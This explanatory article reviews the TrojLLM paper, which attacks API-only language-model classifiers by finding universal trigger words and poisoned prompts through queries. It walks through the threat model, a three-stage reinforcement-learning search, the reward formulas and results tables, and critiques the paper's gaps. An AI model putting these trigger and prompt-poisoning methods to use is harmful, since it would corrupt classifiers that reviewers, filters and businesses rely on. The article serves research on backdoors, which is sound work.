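# TrojLLM: hidden triggers in prompts for language models reached only through an API

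## What is TrojLLM, and what kind of attack does it describe?

TrojLLM is a method for attacking text classifiers that run on large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT. In *TrojLLM*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker who can only send text to such a model and read its replies can find a word that flips its classifications. The attacker can also build a short prompt, the text that sets the model's task, to make the flip more reliable while leaving the model about as accurate as before on ordinary text. On film reviews, one such word and prompt made GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, give the attacker's chosen answer in 96.8% of attempts.

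Jiaqi Xue, Yepeng Liu, Ladislau Bölöni and Qian Lou of the University of Central Florida wrote the TrojLLM paper with Mengxin Zheng of Indiana University Bloomington and Ting Hua and Yilin Shen of Samsung Research America. They presented it as a poster at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in December 2023.

Nearly all the experiments in TrojLLM concern classification, where the model reads a passage and picks one label from a short list. Of the five classification datasets, three contain positive and negative reviews of films or products, one contains subjective and objective sentences, and one contains news stories on four topics. The paper does not cover attacks that persuade a chatbot to give dangerous advice.

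### How a prompt makes a classifier

Suppose a developer wants a language model to classify the film review "The plot goes nowhere and the jokes are stale" as positive or negative. The model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In models of the GPT family, this is the probability that the token comes next; in models such as RoBERTa, it is the probability that the token fills a gap in the text. The developer adds a prompt after the review, such as "Overall, the film was", and compares the probabilities of two label words, "great" and "terrible". If "terrible" has the higher probability, the review is classified as negative. This requires no retraining, and with a different prompt and label words, the same model can sort news stories into world, sports, business and technology.

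Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect accuracy considerably, and automatic searches often find better prompts than people write by hand. These prompts may not make sense to a reader. With the prompt "ExecutiveReviewerRate Absolutely" from the TrojLLM experiments, RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) labels about 94% of ordinary film reviews correctly. That prompt carries an attack, but searches for accuracy alone also produce strings like it, so odd wording is weak evidence of tampering.

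Even if it looks odd, it is a discrete prompt, because it consists of actual tokens. A soft prompt consists of numerical vectors, which go into the model at the point where it would otherwise convert words into numbers. Developers tune these vectors by gradient descent, which means calculating how a small change in each number would alter the model's error, adjusting the numbers accordingly, and repeating. They can't tune tokens this way, because a word like "great" can't be changed by one per cent. Tuning a soft prompt requires access to the model's internals, and the result is meaningless to a human reader and does not carry over to a different model. A discrete prompt is plain text, so anyone can type it, copy it, or post it online.

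This matters because companies offer many of the strongest models only through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to a hosted model and receive its output. The customer has black-box access, meaning that they can't see the model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) or gradients. Some APIs return probabilities, perhaps 0.93 for "terrible" and 0.07 for "great" for the review above, while a label-only API returns only "terrible". Probabilities make it easier to search by trial and error, because a rise from 0.07 to 0.20 for "great" shows that a change helped even when the label is still "terrible".

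Searching for prompts through an API is ordinary and useful in itself. In *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-Trained Language Models*, Diao and colleagues (2023) tuned discrete prompts for RoBERTa and GPT-3 with a limited number of API calls and improved performance on eight benchmarks. TrojLLM uses the same general type of search to attack a model.

### Adversarial inputs and backdoors

Researchers usually sort attacks on machine-learning systems by whether the attacker changed the system. An adversarial input exploits a weakness already present in the unmodified model. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of stray road markings that could send a driverless car into oncoming traffic without any change to the car's software. For text, the equivalent might be an extra word in a review. Many adversarial inputs work only on the one example they were designed for. A universal trigger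 is a fixed token or short string that pushes many different inputs towards the same wrong answer, so it takes much less effort to use.

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the usual account, an attacker plants it during training. *ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors in language models, defines the attack as manipulating the training process so that the model behaves normally on clean inputs but produces the attacker's output when the trigger appears. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes adding examples that contain the trigger to the training data and, in one common variant, replacing their correct labels with the target label, the answer the attacker wants. An attacker targeting a film-review classifier might add a few hundred negative reviews that all contain the same unusual word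 and are all labelled "great". The classifier would still pass ordinary tests, because the test reviews would not contain that word.

TrojLLM does not train the victim model, so GPT-4 has the same parameters before and after the attack. Xue and colleagues therefore justify the word "Trojan" by the role of the prompt. A developer who builds a review sorter picks one prompt and keeps it, and users supply only the reviews. The prompt affects every answer, but users neither see it nor choose it, just as they neither see nor choose the parameters. Xue and colleagues describe such a prompt as "an extension of the LLMs' parameters". Whoever supplies the prompt can then plant hidden behaviour in the system without changing the model.

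The comparison is right about what the whole system computes, but it is weaker in practice. A developer can quickly read, shorten or delete a four-token prompt, and deleting it removes the planted behaviour, while a backdoor in the parameters persists when the developer changes the prompt. Four tokens also leave little room for hiding anything, and only measurement can show how much they add to the effect of the trigger word.

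Later usage has moved toward the broader meaning. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden behaviour in AI systems, lists several stages of training at which backdoors in language models can arise. It also lists in-context learning, in which a model follows a task from material in its prompt without any change to its parameters.

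### Who attacks, and what the attacker needs

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. In TrojLLM, the attacker is any user of the API. They know nothing about the model's architecture, parameters or gradients, and have only 16 labelled examples for each class. For film reviews, that means 32 examples to run the search on and, in the experiments, another 32 to check it.

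The attacker has two conflicting aims. For a review *x* whose correct label is *y*, the attacker wants *f*(*p*, *x*) = *y*, so that the classifier works properly without the trigger. When the trigger *τ* is added to the review, the attacker wants *f*(*p*, *x* ⊕ *τ*) = *y*\*, where ⊕ joins the two texts and *y*\* is the target label, such as "great". Clean accuracy (ACC) measures success at the first aim, as the share of inputs without the trigger that the classifier labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) measures success at the second, as the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the target label. Both measures are needed, because a prompt that made the model answer "great" to everything would have an ASR of 100% but an ACC of only 50% on an evenly balanced set of reviews, and anyone who tested it on a dozen reviews would discard it.

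There are two ways to carry out the attack. In the simpler one, the attacker queries the model until they find a universal trigger, then inserts it into inputs. For example, someone could add the trigger word to the negative film reviews they post so that the model classifies them as positive. This doesn't require the review site's operator to download anything or make a mistake. Since the model and prompt are both clean, this is an adversarial attack by the usual distinction, and Xue and colleagues label it as one.

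The attack depends on the prompt used in the search for a trigger, a condition that gets little attention in the paper. The attacker first finds a clean prompt, called the prompt seed, and then searches for a trigger with that prompt in place. A site that uses a different prompt is computing a different function, so the trigger may work less well there. The threat model includes no step by which the attacker learns the victim's prompt.

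The second mode, the only one that could properly be called a "Trojan", removes that difficulty by getting the victim to use the attacker's prompt. The attacker keeps the prompt seed and adds tokens chosen to strengthen the trigger, which makes a poisoned prompt. The attacker then uploads it to a site where people exchange prompts (Xue and colleagues mention Riku.AI and PromptSource), and an unwitting user downloads it for a classification task.

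This mode depends on the victim doing more than in the first. The victim has to find the prompt, choose it over the alternatives, use it for the task the attacker designed it for, run it on a model where it works, and leave the wording unchanged. But the attacker needs no access to the victim's system to get the prompt into it. Testing the prompt on a batch of ordinary reviews also won't reveal the attack, because the attacker optimised the prompt for good accuracy on such inputs.

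Whichever mode the attacker chooses, the trigger has to appear in the text being classified. A poisoned prompt can sit in a review sorter for months without doing the intended damage if no review contains the trigger. The attacker therefore has to write some of the input or get someone else to include the trigger word. This is easy with product reviews, public comments or email going through a spam filter, because strangers routinely write those inputs. It is much harder when a company classifies its own internal documents.

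There may be a way around this, because many of the triggers in the experiments are everyday English words that honest users also type, such as "Keep" for BERT-large and "Improve" for GPT-4. In work on other backdoors, *ConfGuard* distinguishes backdoors that an attacker sets off from those that ordinary users set off themselves because the trigger is a common word. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* also allows for attacks that rely on an honest user setting off the trigger by accident. TrojLLM's threat model covers only deliberate insertion. Its success rates come from triggers that the experimenters joined to each input, so they don't show what happens when "keep" appears by chance in the middle of a sentence.

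### From TrojPrompt to TrojLLM

The paper changed a good deal during 2023. The June version, called TrojPrompt, reported tests on nine models, none larger than GPT-2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters and which OpenAI released in 2019 for anyone to download. Experimenters can inspect the inside of a downloadable model, so black-box access is a restriction they impose on themselves. That is a legitimate way to test a method, but it left open whether the attack would work on the much larger commercial models that motivated it.

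The October 2023 version of the paper introduced its present name and added results for GPT-J, Llama-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-J and Llama-2 each have between six and seven billion parameters, and their developers had also released them for download. Outsiders could reach GPT-3 and GPT-4 only through the API, so these two results are the main evidence for any claim about closed services. The final list of eight models also includes BERT-large, DeBERTa-large, RoBERTa-large and GPT-2-large. The abstract names GPT-3.5, but the results are for "GPT-3", listed at 175 billion parameters.

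The October revision also added a "probability-free" variant for APIs that return only labels. Xue and colleagues assign the returned label a probability of 1 and every other label a probability of 0, then run the rest of the search as before. Their worked example is GPT-4 classifying film reviews.

TrojLLM was first called TrojPrompt, and the old name still appears in part of the appendix. A citation file at the University of Central Florida also lists the NeurIPS paper under its old title, as Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023), *TrojPrompt*, with the authors in a different order.

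## How does it find a trigger and a poisoned prompt by queries alone?

TrojLLM searches by trial and error. A small language model on the attacker's computer generates candidate words, and the attacker uses the victim model's answers to score them. Xue and colleagues search first for a clean prompt that classifies well, then for a trigger that works with that prompt, and finally for extra prompt tokens that strengthen the trigger. They divide the search into these stages because searching for everything at once would involve far too many combinations and two conflicting goals.

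### The objective

The attacker wants correct answers without the trigger and the target label with it. Equation 1 of the paper adds these two aims into one quantity, which the attacker tries to make as large as possible:

Σ *R*(*f*(*p*, *x*), *y*) + Σ *R*(*f*(*p*, *x* ⊕ *τ*), *y*\*)

Here *f* is the model behind the API, *p* is the prompt, *τ* is the trigger, and *R* measures how well the model's answer matches the label after the comma. The left-hand sum runs over ordinary labelled examples and uses the correct label *y*, while the right-hand sum runs over examples with the trigger added and uses the target label *y*\*.

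The attacker can't tune tokens by gradient descent, and there are too many combinations to try them all. The film-review experiments use four prompt tokens and one trigger token. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257⁵ possible combinations, or about 3 × 10²³.

A crude score of 1 for a match and 0 for a miss shows how the goals conflict. Suppose half the reviews are positive, the target label is "great", and both sums use the same reviews. A prompt that makes the model answer "great" to everything scores half the maximum on the left-hand sum and the full maximum on the right-hand one. A good clean prompt with a useless trigger scores the full maximum on the left-hand sum and half on the right-hand one, because the model already answers "great" to the positive reviews. Both get three quarters of the total possible score, but neither is useful to the attacker. The one-stage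 searches that Xue and colleagues tried did poorly on at least one of the two measures.

### A small model that proposes tokens

The search method comes from *RLPrompt*, by Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), who used it to find accurate prompts rather than to attack models. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. Here each action is choosing a token.

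The policy model, which makes these choices, is built around distilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters. Training leaves those parameters frozen and changes only a small network inserted just before the layer that turns distilGPT-2's internal numbers into token probabilities. This network has one hidden layer of 2,048 units and about 3.1 million parameters, so training it takes little compute.

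In each round, the policy model picks tokens one at a time, each based on those before it, until the prompt reaches a set length. The attacker's program then joins the prompt to each labelled example, sends the result to the victim model, and converts the answers into a reward. Prompts receive a reward only when complete. Training then adjusts the small network so that choices with high rewards become more likely in later rounds.

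This also gets round the problem that tokens are discrete, because the attacker adjusts the parameters of the network that proposes the words rather than the words themselves, and those parameters can change by tiny amounts. The gradients used for the adjustment come from the attacker's own model, so the attacker needs only answers from the victim model.

### Three stages

TrojLLM first searches for a prompt seed, ignoring the trigger. Equation 2 defines this step as finding the policy parameters *θ*ₛ whose prompts earn the most reward on clean examples. The resulting seed is an ordinary prompt, two tokens long in the main experiments, that makes the victim model classify well.

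The attacker then fixes the seed and trains a separate policy model, with the same design but its own parameters, to find a trigger. One token was enough for the three review datasets and for the sentences labelled subjective or objective, but Xue and colleagues used three for the news stories, which are longer. No trigger can reduce clean accuracy at this stage. If an input doesn't contain the trigger, the victim model receives the same seed and input as before, so it gives the same answer. This is the main reason for finding the seed first.

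Equation 4, which states the goal of the trigger search, appears to contain an error. As printed, it compares the model's answer with the correct label *y*, which would produce a word that helps the classifier. The accompanying text and Equation 5 use the target label *y*\*, which the attack requires.

In the last stage, progressive prompt poisoning, the attacker keeps the seed and the trigger and adds tokens to the seed. These tokens accompany every input, including those without the trigger, so they can reduce clean accuracy. The reward in Equation 6 therefore includes both clean accuracy and attack success. The policy model for this stage starts from the parameters it learned while finding the seed, so it does not have to relearn what makes a good prompt for the task.

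Searching for an entirely new prompt would be riskier than keeping the seed and adding tokens to it, because changing one token can alter the model's behaviour abruptly and the attacker chose the trigger to work with this particular seed. Keeping the seed reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, since the added tokens still change the prompt the victim model receives.

Xue and colleagues describe this stage as adding tokens until accuracy and attack success are both high enough, as does *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025). In their main experiments, however, Xue and colleagues always added two tokens. If the added tokens go at the end, the prompt "ExecutiveReviewerRate Absolutely" consists of the seed "ExecutiveReviewer" followed by "Rate Absolutely".

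Working in stages reduces the search from 3 × 10²³ candidates to about 5 billion, made up of about 2.5 billion two-token seeds, 50,257 one-token triggers and another 2.5 billion two-token additions. However, the search never returns to an earlier choice. A slightly less accurate seed might have allowed a much stronger trigger, but the attacker fixes the seed before searching for triggers.

### How the reward works

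The reward depends on a margin: the probability of the wanted label minus the probability of its strongest rival. If the margin is positive, the model has chosen the wanted label, and the program multiplies the margin by 200. Otherwise it multiplies by 180. The paper writes this rule as

*R* = *η*₁^(1 − sign) × *η*₂^sign × margin

with *η*₁ = 180 and *η*₂ = 200. "Sign" equals 1 for a positive margin and 0 otherwise, so the exponents simply switch between the two multipliers. Equation 3 applies the rule to the prompt seed, where the wanted label is the correct one, and Equation 5 applies it to the trigger, where the wanted label is the target.

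The search for a seed might test candidate prompts on the negative review "The plot goes nowhere and the jokes are stale" (the probabilities here are invented). With one candidate, the model gives "terrible" a probability of 0.3 and "great" 0.7, so the margin is −0.4 and the reward is −72. With another, it gives "terrible" 0.8 and "great" 0.2, so the margin is 0.6 and the reward is +120. With four news topics, if the correct label has a probability of 0.4 and the next most likely label has 0.3, the reward is +20, even though the correct label's probability is below one half.

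The larger multiplier is meant to favour correct predictions, but it makes little difference because it is only about 11% larger than the other and the reward passes through zero without a jump where the label changes. Moving a review's margin from −0.1 to +0.1 changes the model's answer and raises the reward by 38, while moving another's from +0.2 to +0.8 raises the reward by 120 without changing the answer. Clean accuracy and attack success rate depend only on the answers, so the search maximises a quantity related to these measures but different from them.

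Both multipliers and the margin come from RLPrompt. Deng and colleagues designed their reward partly to avoid prompts that push every input towards a single class, which a simpler reward based on label probability can produce. TrojLLM's trigger search uses the same formula but replaces the correct label with the target label, so it looks for a word that pushes every input towards the target class.

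The three stages don't depend on this reward. In an appendix, Xue and colleagues apply the stages to rewriting text in a different style, where the model returns a sentence instead of a label. They replace the margin with the sum of three scores, for preserving the content, matching the style and fluency.

### When the API returns only a label

Many hosted models don't return the probabilities that the margin requires. *CAPO* (2025), a later method for finding accurate prompts, treats the lack of gradients and token probabilities as common among closed models. TrojLLM's label-only version treats the returned label as certain, so the margin can only be +1 or −1, and the reward for a seed or trigger can only be +200 or −180.

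The table shows what this loses. It follows one negative review during the trigger search, with "great" as the target label and invented probabilities.

| Probability of "great" | Probability of "terrible" | Margin | Reward with probabilities | Reward with the label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.93 | −0.86 | −154.8 | −180 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.40 | −72 | −180 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | −0.02 | −3.6 | −180 |
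| 0.51 | 0.49 | +0.02 | +4 | +200 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.60 | +120 | +200 |

If the API returns only labels, a trigger that raises the probability of "great" from 0.07 to 0.49 gets no more reward than one that does nothing. A trigger that barely works also gets as much reward as one that works decisively, although the first is more likely to fail on new reviews.

Averaging over many reviews recovers some of the lost detail. Over 32 reviews, each additional review that receives the target label raises the average reward by about 12, so the search in effect counts successes and can rank triggers that change different numbers of answers. But if none of the early candidates changes any answer, they all get the same reward, and the policy model has nothing to learn from. More examples would make the count finer, but the attacker has only 16 per class under the threat model.

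### Adding the two goals together

The last stage scores a prompt on clean and triggered inputs together. Equation 7 adds the clean margin to the attack margin, and Equation 8 multiplies the total by 200 if it is positive and by 180 otherwise. The reward can therefore be positive even when the prompt fails on one kind of input. For example, if the clean margin is 0.9 and the attack margin is −0.3, the total is 0.6 and the reward is +120, although the attack failed on that input.

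Equation 6 instead has a separate reward for each goal, but scoring the two margins separately would not solve the problem. The clean margin would score 180 and the attack margin −54, for a total of +126, slightly higher than before. The problem comes from adding the two goals' scores while the two multipliers are so close.

Improving the attack still raises the reward. If the attack margin in this example rose from −0.3 to +0.1, the reward would rise from +120 to +200. A margin also can't exceed 1, so when the seed already classifies confidently, most of the remaining reward must come from improving the attack. But the reward can also favour a prompt that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. A clean margin of −0.1 with an attack margin of 0.9 gives a reward of +160, more than the original +120, even though the model now misclassifies the clean review. The reward does little to protect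 clean accuracy, which depends more on starting from a good seed and checking accuracy separately afterwards.

With a label-only API, the combined reward is even cruder, because the two margins can add up only to −2, 0 or 2, which gives rewards of −360, 0 and +400. A prompt gets 0 if it classifies the clean review correctly but fails to produce the target label when the trigger is present, or if it produces the target label but misclassifies the clean review.

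### How many queries does it take?

Xue and colleagues do not report how many queries the search makes or what it costs. This is a serious gap in a paper about attacks through an API, where customers usually pay for each request and the provider can limit or inspect requests. In *PromptBoosting* (2022), Hou, O'Connor and colleagues had already criticised prompt searches guided by reinforcement learning for needing many queries. Their alternative needed no more than ten passes through the model for each batch of training examples, and they reported that it trained ten times faster than existing black-box methods.

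RLPrompt's settings give a rough estimate of the number of queries needed. To find a two-token prompt, Deng and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps, tried 16 prompts at each step, and averaged the reward over all the examples. With 32 film reviews, that is 16 × 6,000 × 32, or about 3.1 million classifications. If TrojLLM used the same settings, it would need that many for the prompt seed alone and about twice as many for the last stage, which tests every prompt both with and without the trigger. The attacker could pay for far fewer queries by storing earlier answers, because the policy model proposes the same prompts repeatedly once it begins to favour them.

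Other prompt searches make far fewer calls. In *Dual-Phase Accelerated Prompt Optimization* (2024), finding a prompt for GPT-4 on SST-2, one of the film-review datasets in TrojLLM, took 1,708 calls with the new method and 12,520 with an older method, APO. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) reports averages from about 450 to about 49,000 calls for several methods. These methods search only for accurate prompts, not triggers, so their counts don't show how many calls TrojLLM would need. But the number of calls can vary a hundredfold between methods, so it can't be inferred from TrojLLM's success.

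The number of queries also affects how easily a provider could notice the attack. Under RLPrompt's settings, an attacker who didn't store answers would send each of 32 reviews 96,000 times during the first stage, each time with a short and often meaningless prompt attached.

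## What did the experiments show, and where does the hidden behaviour lie?

Most of TrojLLM's success on film reviews comes from the trigger word, and the poisoned prompt adds only a few percentage points. The prompt contributes much more on news stories when the trigger is short. In a separate test, where a model rewrote sentences in another style, the trigger had almost no effect without the poisoned prompt. Xue and colleagues left out some simple comparisons that would show how far either pattern holds.

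### The tests

The five public datasets are SST-2 and MR (film reviews), CR (product reviews), Subj (subjective and objective sentences), and AG's News (news stories). The texts are short, averaging about 19 words in SST-2 and 38 in AG's News. The search used few examples, but the final scores come from much larger test sets of 1,800 reviews for SST-2, 2,000 texts each for MR, CR and Subj, and 7,600 stories for AG's News.

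The test sets are large enough that the random choice of texts should shift most scores by only a point or two. The search is also partly random, so two runs can end with different words, and the main results don't include the variation in scores between runs.

Xue and colleagues tested only two of the eight victim models, RoBERTa-large and GPT-2-large, on all five datasets. They tested the other six, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, on SST-2 alone.

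### What each stage adds

The main comparison is between TrojLLM and two cruder searches. A joint search looks for the prompt and the trigger at the same time. A prompt-only search fixes an arbitrary rare string, such as "cf", as the trigger and looks for a prompt that makes it work. In the table below, "trigger search" means TrojLLM stopped after its second stage, with the clean prompt seed still in place, and "full method" includes the added prompt tokens. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, both in per cent.

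| Model | Dataset | Joint search | Prompt-only search | Trigger search | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | SST-2 | 76.1 / 52.9 | 47.3 / 98.1 | 91.9 / 93.7 | 93.7 / 96.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | MR | 69.0 / 54.8 | 57.7 / 93.8 | 89.2 / 86.7 | 88.3 / 95.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | CR | 73.1 / 60.3 | 54.0 / 94.5 | 88.7 / 90.1 | 88.4 / 95.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | Subj | 61.4 / 60.7 | 51.6 / 97.4 | 83.1 / 94.3 | 83.4 / 98.0 |
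| RoBERTa-large | AG's News | 58.3 / 27.4 | 26.1 / 93.9 | 80.4 / 94.2 | 82.9 / 98.6 |
| GPT-2-large | SST-2 | 68.8 / 54.0 | 48.3 / 96.1 | 87.3 / 96.1 | 89.5 / 98.4 |
| GPT-2-large | MR | 67.3 / 59.2 | 51.1 / 91.5 | 84.3 / 95.3 | 84.3 / 98.8 |
| GPT-2-large | CR | 68.4 / 60.7 | 56.1 / 93.7 | 85.9 / 95.1 | 88.4 / 98.5 |
| GPT-2-large | Subj | 58.2 / 59.6 | 50.0 / 93.4 | 80.1 / 93.4 | 80.7 / 98.4 |
| GPT-2-large | AG's News | 49.9 / 24.2 | 27.0 / 94.5 | 83.5 / 95.2 | 84.4 / 96.9 |

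The prompt-only search achieved high attack success, but its accuracy was close to guessing. On SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, it reached 98.1% attack success and 47.3% accuracy, about what a model would score by answering "great" to every review. The same pattern held on the other datasets, with accuracy of 50% to 58% for two classes and 26% to 27% for four.

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker can pick a meaningless string and train the model to associate it with the target label. Here, a short prompt failed to make the model associate an arbitrary trigger with that label. Xue and colleagues saw a similar failure when they adapted three older data-poisoning attacks to prompts for CR. Those attacks used rare words, particular sentence structures and substituted synonyms as triggers. Adding more poisoned examples raised attack success but sharply reduced clean accuracy.

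The cause may be the search rather than the prompts, because a prompt that always produces the target label already receives much of the combined reward. Still, TrojLLM did well only when the attacker could search for a trigger that the model already responded to.

The trigger search accounts for most of the attack's success. With the clean seed still in place, the trigger alone achieved success rates of 86.7% to 96.1% across the ten combinations of model and dataset. The added prompt tokens raised the rate by 4.1 points on average, and the largest gain was 8.5 points, on MR with RoBERTa-large. On SST-2 with the same model, the gain was only 3 points, but it cut the share of failed attacks roughly in half, from 6.3% to 3.3%.

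Clean accuracy fell in only two of the ten combinations, by less than a point each time, and rose in seven. The poisoned prompts had four tokens and the prompts they were compared with had two, so the rises don't show that poisoning improves a classifier. The comparison doesn't include a four-token prompt tuned only for accuracy, which might have done better still.

### What counts as a success?

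The paper doesn't say which inputs the attack success rate covers. If the target label is "great" and the test includes positive reviews, the model will label most of those "great" even if the trigger has no effect. Counting them as successes would make the attack look stronger than it is.

The joint search results hint that the count includes every input. If it does, a useless trigger should score about 50% on a balanced two-class dataset and 25% on AG's News, and the joint search scored 53% to 61% and 24% to 27% respectively. If the count left out stories that already belonged to the target class, a useless trigger would succeed only when the model mistook a story for the target class. RoBERTa-large misclassified 41.7% of news stories with the joint-search prompt, so a useless trigger would score about 14% if those mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong topics. The reported score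 was higher, at 27.4%, but a weak trigger could also produce that under this second way of counting.

Some other work avoids the ambiguity. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from a suspect model. It measures how strongly a candidate string causes misclassification by averaging only over examples from outside the target class.

If TrojLLM's success rates cover every input, half of the SST-2 successes could be reviews that needed no attack. A rate of 93.7% would then mean that the trigger flipped at least 87% of negative reviews, and 96.7% would mean at least 93%. The attack would still be strong, but the poisoned prompt would add closer to 6 points than 3 on SST-2.

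### Larger models and label-only services

With the poisoned prompt, GPT-4 classified 87.9% of clean SST-2 reviews correctly, and the attack succeeded 96.8% of the time. Clean accuracy and attack success were 83.1% and 99.9% for GPT-3, and 90.4% and 88.2% for Llama-2. Among the smaller models, they were 82.0% and 99.0% for BERT-large, and 80.9% and 95.7% for DeBERTa-large. Size alone evidently gave little protection, since the attack worked better on GPT-3 than on RoBERTa-large, even though GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters.

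Llama-2 had the lowest attack success rate of these models. If that rate covers every input, including positive reviews, the trigger and prompt may have flipped the model's classification of as few as 76% of the negative reviews.

The accuracy figures for the commercial models are harder to interpret. GPT-4 did worse on clean reviews than RoBERTa-large, a far smaller and older model, and Xue and colleagues give no result for GPT-4 with a clean prompt. The poisoned prompt may have lowered its accuracy by several points, or GPT-4 may do poorly with such short prompts. There is therefore good evidence that the attack leaves ordinary performance intact for RoBERTa-large and GPT-2-large, but very little for GPT-4.

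The same experiments show that the search can succeed without probabilities. The figures for GPT-J, GPT-3 and Llama-2 in the main list of models match those in the paper's label-only comparison, so the attacker reached 99.9% on GPT-3 from labels alone. One likely reason is that many single words can flip a film review's label, so some early candidates would have worked and guided the search. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't show how the label-only search progressed.

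Listing the two kinds of result together also makes the models hard to compare. Llama-2's lower score could mean that the model resists the attack better, or that the search did worse with less information.

Several details in the paper are inconsistent. The text gives an average accuracy of 88.6%, but the label-only table gives 89.2%. The paper also describes the SST-2 prompts as four tokens long, but those printed for GPT-3 and GPT-4 appear to have three. Neither of these small errors would change the overall result. However, Xue and colleagues name GPT-3.5 in the abstract and GPT-3 in the results, so it is unclear which commercial model the attack worked on.

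All of these models have long been superseded, so the results from 2023 don't give a success rate for any current model.

### Moving an attack to another model

An attacker could save money by searching on a small model and using the result on a larger one. Xue and colleagues tested this by applying the trigger and poisoned prompt found on one model to others, averaging over five runs. Moving from RoBERTa-base to the larger RoBERTa-large changed the attack's success rate from 98.3% to 98.7%. Moving from RoBERTa-large to the smaller RoBERTa-distil lowered it from 96.7% to 91.9%. Clean accuracy followed a similar pattern.

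TrojLLM concludes that attacks transfer more easily from small models to large ones. Both of its examples use only models from the RoBERTa family, which have much in common, so they are weak evidence of whether an attack found on RoBERTa would work on GPT-4.

The tests also transfer the trigger and the prompt together, so we can't tell which of them still works on the new model. A trigger word that works because of its ordinary meaning should work on most models that understand English. There is no similarly obvious reason for an odd four-token prompt to work on other models, although RoBERTa-large and RoBERTa-distil may well respond to it in similar ways.

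### Trigger words that already favour the target

For RoBERTa-large on SST-2, the search found the trigger "great". This is also the label word for a positive review, so the attacker has put the desired answer into the text. After "The plot goes nowhere and the jokes are stale great", the model has to choose between "great" and "terrible". Language models often repeat words from their input, and "great" is also evidence of a favourable review, so it isn't surprising that its probability rises.

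The trigger "congratulated" is also plainly positive, as are "enhances" and "Thank" from the June version of the paper. "Keep", "Improve", "Subscribe" and "Join" are less obviously positive, but they are common in advertising, where the surrounding text is usually favourable. The June version described the trigger search as mainly a way of finding "words indicative of the targeted label", which fits "great" exactly.

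The classifier is still at fault. Adding "great" to the end of a damning review shouldn't make it count as positive, and a company that relied on this classifier would have a real problem. But the weakness existed before the attack. Xue and colleagues themselves describe the trigger as effective "even in the absence of a poisoned prompt". "Great" also isn't much of a secret, since it is one of the classifier's own label words, which anyone checking the classifier could try first.

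The fact that a trigger works is poor evidence that somebody planted it. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge asked entrants to find triggers planted in language models. In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) reported that entrants found it much easier to produce strings that triggered the target output than to recover the planted ones. The best entries scored about 0.16 for recovering planted triggers, roughly the score obtained by choosing random sentences similar to the supplied examples. Models evidently respond to many strings that nobody planted, and TrojLLM's second stage searches for such strings.

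### Where the prompt does more

The prompt plays a larger part in the hidden behaviour on news stories. In a separate test on AG's News with RoBERTa-large, Xue and colleagues varied the length of the trigger and the number of tokens added to the prompt seed. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| Trigger length | Clean seed only | One token added | Two tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
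| 1 token | 40.8 | 46.9 | 61.3 |
| 2 tokens | 70.3 | 76.8 | 94.4 |
| 3 tokens | 94.2 | 96.2 | 98.6 |
| 4 tokens | 97.3 | 98.0 | 98.8 |

Clean accuracy stayed between 80.2% and 82.9% throughout. With a two-token trigger, adding two tokens to the prompt raised the attack's success rate from 70.3% to 94.4%, which is good evidence that the prompt contributes to the attack. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, so the added tokens can't simply have pushed every story towards the target topic.

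Poisoning the prompt helps less as the trigger gets longer. Adding two tokens to the prompt raised the success rate by 20 percentage points with a one-token trigger, but by only 4 with three tokens, the length used in the main experiments, and by less than 2 with four. The clean seed with a three-token trigger had a success rate of 94.2%, almost the same as the poisoned prompt's 94.4% with a two-token trigger. An attacker who writes the input can add the third token without persuading anyone to download a prompt. The poisoned prompt is therefore useful mainly when the trigger has to be short, for example to avoid notice.

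Even a gain of 24 points doesn't establish that the prompt responds only to the chosen trigger. The added tokens may have made the classifier easier to sway with any words related to the target topic. A person might then find other triggers by accident, and the behaviour would be a general weakness rather than a hidden response to one trigger. Testing a few other short strings with the same poisoned prompt would show which explanation is right.

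The clearest case comes from outside classification. In the appendix, Xue and colleagues attacked GPT-2-XL while it rewrote sentences in a different style. The material came from a collection of about 18,000 sentence pairs, each matching a line from Shakespeare's plays with a modern translation. Separate automatic measures scored each output for content, style and fluency. The attacker wanted the style score to collapse when the trigger was present while the other two scores held steady. These are the averages for 1,400 test inputs:

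| Prompt | Input | Content | Style | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Without trigger | 48.1 | 67.2 | 86.9 |
| Clean | With trigger | 47.5 | 66.8 | 83.2 |
| Poisoned | Without trigger | 47.4 | 65.5 | 84.6 |
| Poisoned | With trigger | 46.9 | 32.5 | 84.8 |

With the clean prompt, the trigger lowered the style score by only 0.4 points. With the poisoned prompt, it roughly halved the score, from 65.5 to 32.5, while content and fluency barely changed. Without the trigger, the poisoned prompt lowered the style score by only 1.7 points. The large drop the attacker wanted therefore required both the poisoned prompt and the trigger, which is much closer to what people usually mean by a backdoor.

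The result also comes from a single experiment on one modest model, and the paper prints neither the trigger nor the prompt, so a reader can't tell whether the trigger is obviously connected with the task. The result doesn't carry over to film reviews, where the trigger was already strong with the clean seed.

### The missing comparisons

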